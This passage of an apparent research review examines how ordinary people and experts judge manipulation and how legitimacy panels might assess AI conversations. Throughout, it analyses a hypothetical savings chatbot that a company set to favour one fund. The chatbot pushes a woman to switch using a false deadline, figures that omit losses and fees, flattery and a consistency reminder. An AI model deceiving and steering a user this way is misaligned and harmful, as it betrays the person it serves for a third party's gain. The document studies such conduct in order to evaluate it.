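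Leaving out the techniques rated beyond manipulation gives a fairer test of whether covertness predicts the influence ratings. The remaining 28 techniques averaged below 4, which places them between persuasion and manipulation. Among these, influence still correlates with harm at .63 but with covertness at only .09, so participants found the techniques closer to manipulation more harmful but hardly more hidden. These correlations use averages from a single sample, and a few techniques could shift them.

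### Limits of the ratings

The influence scale puts manipulation halfway to coercion, so a higher score doesn't mean "more manipulative". Someone who thinks guilt-tripping is extremely manipulative but not at all coercive should give it a 4, and so should someone who thinks it is only mildly manipulative. Stating contractual terms averaged 5.04, higher than guilt-tripping, probably because people thought a contract leaves less room to refuse rather than because they found it more manipulative.

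Averages near the middle are also ambiguous because they can come from either agreement or disagreement among participants. Making a request averaged 3.52, close to manipulation, but its ratings had the widest spread of the 40 techniques, so many participants must have placed it near one end of the scale or the other. Participants agreed fairly closely on flattery, which averaged 3.64.

Participants placed flattery near manipulation but thought it almost harmless, which is also evidence against the view that the folk concept is simply about harm. The link between influence and harm comes partly from the wording of the harm scale. Muir and colleagues described the top of that scale as threatening and malicious as well as harmful, so threats were bound to score high on both scales.

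Participants could also see dictionary definitions of persuasion, manipulation and coercion. The definitions helped ensure that everyone was rating roughly the same thing, but they make the results a less direct guide to the folk concept, because some ratings may reflect how people apply a dictionary entry. A lay assessor who sees only the word "manipulative" on a form might apply it differently.

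Participants saw the techniques with almost no context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether a tactic seems manipulative can depend on details that a short description omits. Participants who rated guilt had to imagine those details, and one who pictured unpaid work may have judged it differently from one who pictured theft. All the descriptions involved a persuader who stood to gain. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people judge influence meant to help the person, such as encouragement to exercise.

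The study also can't show whether people distinguish manipulation from coercion. The main cluster analysis produced no separate manipulation group. When Muir and colleagues included all five ratings, three of their five runs produced three groups, but the groups overlapped too much to be useful. Ordinary people may see manipulation and coercion as much the same thing, but participants never rated the two separately, so anyone who saw a sharp difference had no good way to show it.

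The list of 40 techniques also omits lying, an important gap for the savings transcript. The closest match to the transcript's false deadline is reminding people of scarcity, but participants didn't know whether the scarcity was real. If an auditor matched the chatbot's four moves to the list, the evidence would score 2.24, the deadline 3.29, the compliment 3.64 and the reminder 4.06. The deadline would look milder than the compliment, although it is objectionable on all seven expert accounts. That ranking would be misleading because it doesn't account for the deadline being false or for the omission of losses and fees.

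Participants also differed in how suspicious they were. Muir and colleagues compared the 21 people who most disliked being told what to do with the 16 who minded least. The first group rated techniques as more harmful, more effective and more hidden. They also placed the techniques slightly nearer to coercion, but that difference was not statistically significant. The groups were small, but these results suggest that a suspicious assessor may see more harm in a conversation without being much more likely to call it manipulative.

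### Examples people volunteer

The other approach is to ask people for their own examples instead of giving them a prepared list. In *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, Osman (2019) asked 399 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia to describe a typical situation in which they thought someone had used psychological research on the unconscious to manipulate behaviour. Three coders sorted the answers.

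Marketing, including advertising and sales, made up 45.1% of the examples. Research made up 18.0%, politics 6.3%, media 4.8% and therapy 4.3%. Another 18.3%, including dating, casinos and police tactics, fitted none of these categories. The pattern did not differ significantly between the four countries. People mentioned advertising jingles, products at eye level on supermarket shelves, placebo pills, and political advertisements aimed at particular groups of voters.

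Many of these examples may not come from experience. Of the 106 people who mentioned advertising, 45% referred to subliminal messages or something similar. In a press release from Queen Mary University of London, Osman called subliminal advertising a myth and said that research had shown it could not influence what people buy. In a later article, *Free will* (2023), she wrote that psychologists had not settled whether such methods work. Either way, people don't notice subliminal messages, so they have to infer that one was there or rely on what they have heard about advertising.

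A later survey, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, asked 961 people in 27 countries for personal experiences instead. Marketing again accounted for 45% of the examples, research and media for 11% each, politics for 3% and therapy for 2%. The share for research may be lower because the 2019 instructions had mentioned psychological research, which probably brought laboratories and placebo pills to mind.

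Where people suspect manipulation also depends on whether they are thinking about their own experience. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports three studies, with 222, 377 and 283 participants. People suspected such manipulation most in research and therapy when they thought about it in general, but most in media and marketing when they thought about situations they had been in themselves. Members of a legitimacy panel judge other people's conversations, so their suspicions might be closer to the general pattern, but none of these studies tested that.

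All these surveys asked about influence outside awareness. In 2019 Osman told participants that the unconscious influences what we do without our being aware of how, and then asked for examples of its use. This suited her purpose, which was to study beliefs about free will, but it made covertness part of the question. A participant who first thought of a nagging partner or a mother's guilt trip would have had to think of something else. The answers therefore can't show that people think manipulation has to be hidden.

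The question may also affect which manipulators people mention. Most of the examples involve companies, researchers or political campaigns, and hardly any of the coders' categories concern friends or family. This might equally reflect what people think manipulation is or whom they expect to use psychological research.

### Manipulated but still free

Osman then asked whether people think such influence takes away their freedom. In a second experiment, 198 new participants read 16 of the volunteered examples, lightly edited. They rated each from 0 to 10 on how far the method influenced behaviour unconsciously and how far the behaviour was still a free choice. Osman expected that the more unconscious influence people saw, the less free choice they would see, but she found no significant correlation. In a third experiment, with 100 people in the UK, she found a weak correlation in the expected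 direction.

The kind of example mattered more. For hypnotherapy, participants rated free choice about two points lower than unconscious influence in the second experiment and almost three points lower in the third. The research examples gave similar results. The political examples described targeted advertisements and coaching for party leaders on how to dress and speak. For these, participants rated free choice 1.22 points higher than unconscious influence in the second experiment, but the gap shrank to about half a point in the third and was no longer significant. For marketing, a small gap in favour of free choice in the second experiment disappeared in the third.

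Osman's 2023 article reports that further studies found much the same. Most of the eight studies, which had 1,230 participants in total, showed no reliable correlation between how much manipulation people saw and how free they thought the choice was. Participants rated the choice completely free 8.4% of the time and not free at all 3.7% of the time. Nearly all the other ratings fell in between, so people mostly thought that some freedom remained.

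This doesn't necessarily mean that people think a choice is free when manipulation has succeeded. Osman suggests that people may expect the methods not to work on them. Someone who believes that an advertisement had no effect on her can consistently say that the advertiser tried to manipulate her and that she chose freely. In support of this explanation, the more vividly participants imagined being manipulated, the more they thought it reduced their freedom. Osman also suggests that people may not mind being steered when little is at stake, as when they buy a cheap tube of toothpaste.

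The wording of the 2019 experiments is another limit on what they show about manipulation. Participants rated how far a method influenced behaviour "unconsciously", in a question that did not use the word "manipulation". Osman had also edited the examples to make them more neutral. One participant had written about supermarkets "manipulating people into purchasing particular things", but in the edited version supermarket displays only influenced purchases. The two experiments therefore show how people relate unconscious influence to freedom, which is not quite the same as how they relate manipulation to freedom.

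Muir and colleagues' ratings partly agree with Osman's. Participants' influence ratings were not significantly related to how little choice they thought they would have. Even threats, a standard form of coercion, scored only 4.31 out of 7 for lack of choice. Participants seem to have thought they could still say no, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine giving in.

An assessor could therefore believe both that the woman in the savings transcript chose freely and that the chatbot manipulated her. If a panel asked assessors only whether she was still free to choose, it would not learn whether they thought the chatbot had manipulated her. The panel would also need to ask whether the chatbot's influence was acceptable.

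### What the two methods can show

Muir and colleagues asked everyone about the same techniques, both open and hidden, so they could compare how people judged them, while Osman asked only about hidden influence. The rating study by Muir and colleagues is therefore better evidence on whether manipulation has to be covert, despite the problems with its scale. It gives some reason to think that lay assessors would call an open guilt trip manipulative, but much less reason to think that they would accept a hidden purpose, because no participant found out afterwards that a friendly speaker had wanted something all along.

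The volunteered examples are more useful for finding kinds of influence that a researcher's list leaves out. Muir and colleagues looked only at what one person says to another, which excluded supermarket shelves and targeted advertisements. But the company's instruction to favour one fund is a bit like a supermarket putting a product at eye level, since in both cases someone arranges things before the customer arrives. Osman's participants readily named that kind of arrangement once she asked about hidden influence. However, the share of people who mention a kind of influence doesn't measure how bad they think it is. Advertising might come up more often than hypnosis because people see more of it.

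None of these studies can show that hiding an influence makes people more likely to call it manipulative. Guilt differs from humour in how hidden it is, but also in how unpleasant it is, how much pressure it applies and when people tend to use it. To separate these, a researcher would have to change only how hidden the influence is. For example, she could tell two groups about the company's instruction and show both the savings transcript, but give one group a version with an added line in which the chatbot tells the woman about the instruction. If the groups differed in how manipulative they found the chatbot, the disclosure would be the likely reason.

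## Which features of a case change the lay judgement?

In a vignette experiment, different people rate versions of a short invented case that differ in only one or two features. This lets researchers separate features that usually occur together in real life. They have tested if it matters whether an influencer gives reasons, who he is, and whether he explains his purpose. In two sets of experiments on lies and intentions, participants judged consent and blame rather than manipulation, so the results bear on manipulation only by analogy.

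### Giving reasons

In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked Americans recruited online to imagine that someone or something had influenced one of their decisions. In the voting case, a man sways them against re-electing the mayor, giving reasons in some versions and none in others. In the eating case, a phone app recommended by a local health centre gets them to eat better, either by texting them reasons several times a day or by flashing subliminal images of healthy food.

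Participants rated from 1 to 100 how manipulative, objectionable and welcome they would find the influence. Niker and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the vignette, for example by thinking the man had given reasons when he hadn't. That left 403 people in the voting case and 428 in the eating case.

In both cases, people found the influence less manipulative when it came with reasons. Niker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, a statistical method that separates the contributions of several features. The weight for giving reasons was −9.1 in the voting case and −11 in the eating case. Judging by the very small p-values, the researchers seem to have coded the two versions as −1 and +1. That puts the versions two units apart, so each weight is probably half the gap between the groups. On that reading, giving reasons lowered the rating by about 18 points in the voting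 case and 22 in the eating case.

The voting case is the better test of whether a lack of reasons makes influence seem manipulative. The app's subliminal images give no reasons, but they are also hidden, so either feature could explain the result. The man in the voting case also gives no reasons, but he doesn't obviously hide anything, and people still found him more manipulative.

The vignettes did not specify what the reasons were or how good they were. The results therefore show that people respond to the presence of reasons, but not whether they respond to their quality. The chatbot in the savings transcript offers reasons in the form of figures on the fund's past gains. An assessor who reacted like these participants might think better of the conversation because of those figures, even though they are misleading without the losses and fees. The results don't show whether she would still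 give the chatbot credit once she knew about the omission.

### Four philosophical criteria in one survey

*Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication* (Dekker, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports a Dutch survey that measured several of the philosophers' criteria at once. The survey asked people about an invented campaign whose poster asked owners of solar panels to do their laundry when the sun was shining, like their neighbours. Every version of the description explained that the campaign relied on people's tendency to copy others who resemble them.

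Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they saw an intention to manipulate. They were divided, with an average of about 3 and 41 of the 100 choosing 4 or 5. They then answered questions about four criteria: bypassing reason, trickery, covertness and indifference. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes indifference as a manipulator's lack of concern for whether his method reveals reasons. Klenk co-supervised the thesis. At the end, respondents could define manipulation in their own words.

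| Criterion | Correlation with perceived manipulation | Definitions that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | .42 | 19 |
| Covertness | .22 | 9 |
| Trickery | .21 | 18 |
| Indifference | −.09 (not significant) | 0 |

When Dekker tested the criteria together, only bypassing reason significantly predicted perceived manipulation (p = .043). In her summary, she also describes indifference as empirically supported, but its effect was not significant (p = .071), and its simple correlation with perceived manipulation was slightly negative. Nobody mentioned indifference when defining manipulation. These results give little reason to think that ordinary people look for it.

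They are not a very good test of Klenk's account, though. Dekker's questions were about whether the campaign's makers explained their reasons and tried to educate people. Klenk's account is about why the makers chose their method, which a respondent could hardly judge from a short description of a poster.

Trickery and covertness may still matter. Both had weak but significant correlations with perceived manipulation, and people who thought the campaign bypassed reason also tended to think it was tricky and secretive (correlations of .57 and .56). With that much overlap and only 100 respondents, the joint analysis could do little to separate the three criteria. The campaign also told no lies, so respondents had little trickery to react to. In their own definitions of manipulation, they mentioned trickery almost as often as bypassing reason.

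The result for bypassing reason fits with what Niker and colleagues found. In one of two questions on it, Dekker asked whether the campaign's makers were trying to avoid factual information, which is close to asking whether they withheld reasons. But Dekker measured this criterion and did not vary it. Respondents also judged whether the campaign was manipulative before they answered the questions about criteria, so some who had judged it manipulative may then have agreed with any criticism of it.

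The survey has other limits. Dekker used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, and 42% of them were aged 18 to 24. About half had a university degree or were studying for one. She dropped 52 of the original 152 responses because those respondents could not correctly say who ran the campaign. She wrote the questions on the four criteria herself, and all of them concerned one poster about laundry.

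### Trust in the source

Niker and colleagues also varied who did the influencing. In the voting case, the man was either a close friend who shared the participant's worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview the participant didn't know. In the eating case, the health centre was either one the participant used regularly and believed to share their interests, or one they had never used. People found the trusted sources less manipulative, with regression weights of −7.7 and −8.9, a little smaller than those for giving reasons.

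A close friend differs from an acquaintance in more than worldview, so Niker and colleagues ran a further experiment with 382 people that varied familiarity and worldview separately. Sharing a worldview had a weight of −6.3, while familiarity had a weight of −2.7, which was borderline significant. Judgements therefore apparently depended most on whether people thought the influencer shared their worldview. None of the experiments included an influencer with opposing views, so they don't show how people would judge one.

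Trust reduced people's objections more than it changed what they called manipulative. People found it somewhat less objectionable for a trusted centre to flash subliminal images at them than for an unfamiliar centre to send them reasons, but they did not rate the trusted centre's app as less manipulative than the unfamiliar centre's. It seems people can regard an influence as manipulative and mind it less because they trust the source.

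Dekker's survey also varied the source, but with a different result. Half of her respondents read that the Dutch government ran the campaign, and half that an invented energy company did. Respondents were clearly more sceptical of the company (an average of 3.45 out of 5, compared with 2.68 for the government). Yet they saw only slightly more manipulation in the company's campaign (3.20 compared with 2.97), and the difference was not significant. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because being sceptical of an energy company is different from not knowing an acquaintance's worldview. Dekker's sample could also easily have missed a modest effect.

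Trust may also have the opposite effect. Dekker cites a 2015 study by De Vries and colleagues, who found that people saw more manipulation in a message when they had expected its source to be legitimate. If someone takes a chatbot for a neutral adviser and then learns that it had a sales target, she might feel more manipulated by it than by a salesman, whom she would expect to have one.

Attitudes to the cause may also bias judgements. Respondents in Dekker's survey who doubted climate change were more likely to say that the campaign bypassed reason and used trickery (correlations of .22 and .28), but no more likely to call it manipulative (−.02). The people in Muir and colleagues' study who most disliked being told what to do showed a similar pattern. An assessor's sympathies may therefore affect the faults she finds in a campaign more than whether she calls it manipulative, though neither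 study was designed to test this.

The findings on trust are hard to apply to a panel because the participants in Niker and colleagues' experiments judged influence on themselves, while a panel's assessors judge influence on someone else. An assessor who likes the company behind the savings chatbot might be lenient even if the woman distrusts the company, and one who dislikes it might be too severe with a chatbot she had good reason to trust. To find out whose trust matters, a researcher would have to vary the user's relationship with the company and measure the assessor's separately.

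### Hiding and explaining

Much of the research on open and hidden influence concerns nudges. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people towards one option without removing the others, such as making that option the default. According to Niker and colleagues, earlier studies found that people prefer open nudges to hidden ones because they consider open nudges less manipulative. This supports the view that covertness matters to ordinary people, at least for nudges.

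Dekker's survey included an experiment on something similar. Half of her respondents read that the campaign explained its purpose, which was to reduce peak demand on the power grid and so the risk of power cuts. The other half read that it did not explain why the behaviour mattered. The explanation lowered the campaign's average rating for covertness from 2.86 to 2.46 out of 5, and its average rating for indifference from 3.49 to 3.07.

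The explanation made almost no difference to perceived manipulation. Combining Dekker's published averages gives 3.08 without the explanation and 3.06 with it. With only about 50 people in each group, the true difference could be as much as half a point in either direction. Even so, the result is evidence against the simple view that people find an influence less manipulative whenever it seems less hidden.

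One possible reason is that the explanation revealed only the campaign's purpose. All the respondents already knew its method, because every description said it relied on people's tendency to copy their neighbours. A respondent who objected to that method would still have objected to it after hearing about the power grid. If Dekker had withheld the method from half of the respondents, the ratings might have differed more.

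Her pre-test gives a hint of this. She first had twelve people read a message as if the government had addressed it to them, and only one said it used manipulation. For the main survey, she described the campaign from the outside and named the psychological effect behind it, and 41% of respondents gave one of the two highest ratings. She changed the message, the questions and the point of view at once, and the pre-test sample was tiny, so the comparison can't establish the effect of any one change. But it fits the idea that outsiders who know how an influence works are more likely to call it manipulative than the people it targets.

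We therefore need to distinguish disclosure to a panel from disclosure to the user. If assessors in the savings case learn that the company set the chatbot to favour the fund, they know about a setting that was hidden from the woman. Assessors who ask themselves whether the influence was easy to see might answer from their own point of view and find it obvious. To judge whether it was covert, they would have to imagine what the woman could have known.

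### Lies

Nearly every expert account objects to the savings chatbot's use of deception, in the form of a false deadline. The best-known evidence on how ordinary people judge agreement obtained by deception comes from research on consent. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), gave Americans short cases in which one person lies to get another to agree, knowing that the other would refuse if they knew the truth. Most theorists of consent would say that such agreement is not valid. Sommers asked participants to rate how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much).

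| Lie | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| A married man says that he is single before sex | 100 | 77.2 |
| A surgeon says that insurance will cover an operation | 97 | 66.6 |
| Police say that they are looking only for drugs | 58 | 82.5 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 72.6 |
| A seller says that a house has no termites | 48 | 73.3 |
| A man lies about having HIV before sex and transmits it | 52 | 49.4 |

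Sommers repeated the first five cases with a nationally representative sample of 252 people, 231 of whom passed an attention check. Most again saw agreement obtained by deception as consent.

The surgery case is most like the savings transcript because the lie is about money. A patient wants an elective ankle operation only if his insurance pays, and his doctor falsely tells him it will. Two thirds of participants rated his consent above the midpoint, and 35% gave it the maximum rating.

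These participants rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness on average, even though they thought the woman had consented, so they were not simply tolerant of lying. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) offers an explanation. It found that people's view of whether consent is valid depends on whether the person has the capacity to make autonomous decisions, not on whether she used it in this case. Whether she used it seemed to affect how wrong they thought the act was.

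The type of lie may matter as well. Sommers found that people were more likely to think a lie prevents consent if it was about the nature of an act than if it was about something incidental to it, which resembles an old legal distinction. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) accepts that ordinary people think some lies prevent consent and others don't. But it warns that explaining the difference by what is "essential" to an act risks being circular, unless researchers can measure what is essential without asking about consent.

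Consent and manipulation are separate questions. Sommers describes her cases as ones in which deceit is used to manipulate someone into accepting, but she did not ask participants whether they would use that word. They might well have said that the surgeon manipulated his patient and that the patient consented. Her results suggest that lay assessors could say the woman in the savings transcript agreed to switch funds despite the false deadline, because the deadline is a lie about when the offer ends, not about what the fund is. The results don't show whether they would also call the chatbot manipulative.

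Sommers used only outright lies in her cases and deliberately excluded omissions, so her results can't show how people would judge the chatbot's other fault, giving accurate figures that leave out the losses and fees.

### A third party's intentions

In the savings case, the company is the party that most clearly intends to steer the woman, but it takes no part in the conversation. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), studied how the intentions of someone in the background affect people's judgements. In their main story, a government destroys food stores, a shortage follows, and hungry workers raid a village and kill people. The government planned this to start a war in one version, and destroyed the food by accident in the other. The workers never learn about the plan, so their situation is the same in both.

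Seventy-eight people each read one of the two versions and rated how far they agreed that the workers should be blamed. They blamed the workers less for the same act when someone else had wanted them to do it. Average agreement was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was deliberate, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized.

In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government's plan stayed the same and only the village that the workers attacked changed. People blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the village the government had in mind than when they attacked a different one (averages of 3.89 and 4.27, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations). Since the government had set out to use the workers in both versions, the blame was lower because the workers did exactly what it wanted.

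Phillips and Shaw think that people see the planner as causing the other person's action. In a third experiment, participants agreed more strongly that the government had made the workers attack when the shortage was deliberate, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame. Further experiments with other stories gave similar results and counted against the alternative explanations that people have a fixed amount of blame to share out and that they imagine a deliberate shortage as worse.

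This evidence concerns blame for the person acted upon, not whether an influence is manipulative, but it fits Cohen's metaphor of one person operating another like a machine. People who learned about the government's plan were more inclined to see the workers as operated from a distance. Assessors might likewise see the woman's decision as more the company's doing if they learned that the company had set the savings chatbot to favour the fund, and as more her own if they learned that the same replies came from an accident of training.

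A chatbot complicates this comparison because it stands between the company and the woman. Phillips and Shaw cite earlier experiments in which people blamed someone less for a selfish act when he carried it out through an intermediary. Those intermediaries were people who could have refused. Assessors might blame the company less if they see a chatbot as a similar intermediary, but not if they see it as a tool.

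### Which features have support from more than one study

The presence of reasons is the best-supported feature. Niker and colleagues found that giving reasons lowered ratings of manipulation in two different cases, and Dekker found that people who saw more manipulation also thought that the campaign bypassed reason. The two studies have different weaknesses, so the same flaw is unlikely to have produced both results. But neither establishes how people react to selective or false reasons.

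Trust in a like-minded source affected the ratings in three experiments, but the same team ran all of them, and Dekker found no significant effect when she varied the source differently. The evidence on covertness is mixed. The nudge studies suggest it matters, and Dekker found a weak correlation. But explaining the campaign's purpose did not change her respondents' verdicts, and Muir and colleagues found that the techniques people placed closer to manipulation were more harmful but hardly more hidden.

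The evidence that harm affects judgements of manipulation is weaker than Muir and colleagues' ratings suggest. In Dekker's survey, perceived harm was uncorrelated with perceived manipulation (−.001). But her harm question was one of a pair about the effects of manipulation, so respondents may not have been thinking about the harm done by a laundry poster. It is still an assumption that lies and a third party's intentions affect judgements of manipulation as they affect judgements of consent or blame. Researchers could easily test this by giving people Sommers's or Phillips and Shaw's stories again and asking how manipulative the liar or the government was.

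## Are experts better judges of manipulation, or do they only judge differently?

Lay people's judgements of manipulation respond to some features that philosophers also stress, such as whether the influencer gives reasons, and to others that most definitions leave out, such as whether the influencer shares their worldview. "Expert" can mean several things here, and not all of them clearly make someone a better judge, so this difference alone doesn't show that lay people get manipulation partly wrong or that experts should judge it instead.

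### Three kinds of expertise

A panel might want members with a worked-out concept of manipulation, skill at spotting tactics, or knowledge of the conversation's subject. A philosopher might have only the first, a persuasion researcher only the second, and a financial adviser only the third. In the savings transcript, each kind of expertise would help the panel judge a different move.

An assessor with **knowledge of the subject** would catch the selective evidence. The chatbot's figures on past gains are accurate, so nothing in the transcript looks wrong. A financial adviser would notice that the chatbot never mentioned losses or fees, while a philosopher who knew nothing about funds might take the figures for rational persuasion. The adviser would normally count as a lay assessor, because she has no training in the study of manipulation. A panel of only manipulation experts could therefore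 miss selective evidence that a lay panel with one adviser would notice.

**Skill at spotting tactics** would help a persuasion researcher recognise the reminder as an appeal to consistency, one of Cialdini's principles. Most readers would think the chatbot had simply paid attention to what the woman said.

A worked-out concept of manipulation matters most for judging the compliment. Anyone can see the compliment, but many lay assessors would probably let it pass, since participants in Muir and colleagues' study thought flattery almost harmless. A philosopher who defines manipulation as bypassing reason would object to it, while one who defines it as pressure would not. An assessor's concept determines what she objects to in the transcript, but it doesn't help her see anything new there.

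None of these would establish that the deadline is false, because that takes the terms of the offer.

We can say that one assessor judged better than another when there is a fact to check. Whether the fund charges fees is such a fact, so an adviser who notices the omission has judged better on that point. A panel could also learn this from a written briefing, if its writer thinks to include the fees. When a philosopher and a lay assessor disagree about the compliment, they have no comparable fact to check, so their disagreement doesn't show which of them is right.

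### Beliefs about how persuasion works

People without training seem to know quite a lot about persuasion. Friestad and Wright (1995), in *Persuasion Knowledge*, compared lay people's and consumer researchers' beliefs about how television advertising influences its audience. They concluded that the two groups shared many basic beliefs about the psychology of persuasion, with some differences. Lay people and researchers may differ about subliminal advertising, since Osman's participants mentioned it often and she called it a myth.

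The shared beliefs are a reason to doubt that lay assessors need an expert to explain how a message is supposed to work. But the study didn't examine which persuasion people call manipulative. A lay person and a researcher could agree that compliments make customers more willing to buy and still disagree about whether giving one is manipulative. Someone who knows that a tactic works may also fail to notice it in a long conversation. And the study is three decades old and concerned television advertisements, which can't refer back to something a viewer said ten minutes earlier.

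Lay beliefs about persuasion may also affect how people judge its effect on others. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which people thought superficial advertisements would persuade others more easily than themselves. The researchers suggested this was because people assume others are less inclined to think things through. Legitimacy panels judge influence on other people, so an assessor who is sure the compliment would never work on herself might still expect it to work on the woman.

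### Why philosophers' judgements might deserve more weight

The argument for giving experts more say about the concept itself starts from the way philosophers test a definition against their judgements about particular cases. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, call this the method of cases. For example, Gorin's story about James and Jacques counts against the idea that manipulation must subvert reasoning, but only if James manipulates Jacques. Philosophers mostly rely on their own judgement that he does.

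Experiments have made this reliance look risky. Ordinary people's moral judgements about invented cases can change with the order or wording of the cases. Some philosophers reply that most of these experiments tested students and other untrained people. They argue that philosophers, who spend years comparing cases and drawing distinctions, should be less easily swayed. The philosopher Steven Hales, whom Buckwalter quotes, wrote in 2006 that professional philosophers' intuitions are "much more reliable" than those of inexperienced students or ordinary people. Buckwalter compares this with asking builders rather than non-builders how to put up a building.

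This argument is known as the expertise defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that it requires philosophers' judgements to be both different from other people's and better. Whether they are better is hard to test, because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers. Researchers have therefore tested the weaker claim that philosophers' judgements stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. If someone calls an act wrong under one description and acceptable under another that means the same thing, at least one of those judgements must be mistaken.

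### The order of the cases

Most of this research uses trolley problems. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. Many people accept flipping the switch, but most think pushing is wrong.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar extent. People who read Push first tended to condemn pushing and then judge the switch similarly, while those who read Switch first tended to accept the switch but still condemn pushing.

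The same researchers then tried to find conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and one other case, which was Push for half of them and Drop for the other half. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across all participants, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second.

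The table shows how many people gave both of their cases the same rating.

| Participants and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists look more easily swayed than other philosophers, but this analysis included only 99 of them and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .06). Philosophers as a whole showed slightly smaller order effects than other academics, but that difference was not significant either (p = .08). So philosophical training may give a little protection, but the results make it unlikely that it gives much.

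Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems, or who claimed expertise on them.

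### Saving 200 or losing 600

The same participants also read about disasters, in a format made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under Programme A.

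People usually prefer the gamble when the options describe deaths and the safe option when they describe lives saved, and philosophers did too. In the first disaster they read about, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% chose it when they described lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on such framing effects were no less subject to them.

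One reply is that the two wordings don't mean quite the same thing. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". The safe option would then sound better in the first wording than in the second, and it would be rational to respond differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this should also have happened with the second disaster people read about, but the wording had a weaker effect there. They also think experts would probably have known the numbers were meant to be exact. They allow that some other explanation might show the responses to be rational.

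### You or Jim

Tobia and colleagues varied whether the person acting in a moral dilemma was "you" or someone else. In one case, soldiers are about to kill twenty villagers but will spare the other nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Of 62 philosophers, 36% of those who read the "you" version said the visitor was morally obliged to shoot, compared with 9% of those who read about "Jim". Students showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim". In a version of the Switch case, 89% of philosophers thought it permissible for "you" to flip the switch, and 64% thought it permissible for "John". An earlier study had found the reverse among students.

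These results came from small groups, and later work has not supported them. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, included the same kind of change in a much larger study and concluded that it probably has no effect on either group. They also mention another failed replication. If the original results were sound, they would suggest that philosophers judge differently from other people but no better, and they would matter for legitimacy panels, whose members always judge what happened to someone else.

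Their study tested five such influences on moral philosophers and lay people. Together, the five affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. When each influence was analysed separately, the wording of the disaster case significantly affected philosophers, as in the earlier research. Lay people were also affected by the wording of a case in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards one. They were more willing to say he should do it when the question mentioned the five he would save than when it mentioned the one he would kill.

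Horvath and Wiegmann regard the shark case as a real advantage for philosophers. This seems a little too strong, because an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be about the same size in both. In a reply to a reader, one of them acknowledged that the lay result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he expected it to replicate. Even if it does, they say, nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which of the five influences philosophers would resist.

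### How much this counts against expert assessors

These experiments give little support to either claim of the expertise defence. Philosophers' moral judgements were mostly close to other people's, and about as easily swayed. But all of the cases involved killing or letting people die, and none involved manipulation. Philosophers of manipulation have spent years on cases of flattery, guilt and deceit, and might judge those more steadily. However, most of the philosophers in the 2015 study already knew trolley problems well, and that familiarity didn't make their judgements steadier.

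Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They still doubt that a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on trolley problems, would change her answers with the order of the cases. They also cite evidence that philosophers do better than others on simple mathematical problems whose obvious answer is wrong, and that philosophy graduate students are better than several comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. These skills could be useful on a panel. If the savings chatbot had argued that the fund must be well managed because it rose in a year when every fund rose, a philosopher might be quicker to see the flaw.

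Philosophers are also good at giving reasons for their verdicts, but this may not make the verdicts more reliable. At the end of the 2012 experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. It is often used to explain why pushing is worse than flipping the switch. According to *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. Some of them seem to have let the order of the cases shape their judgements and then chosen a principle to fit.

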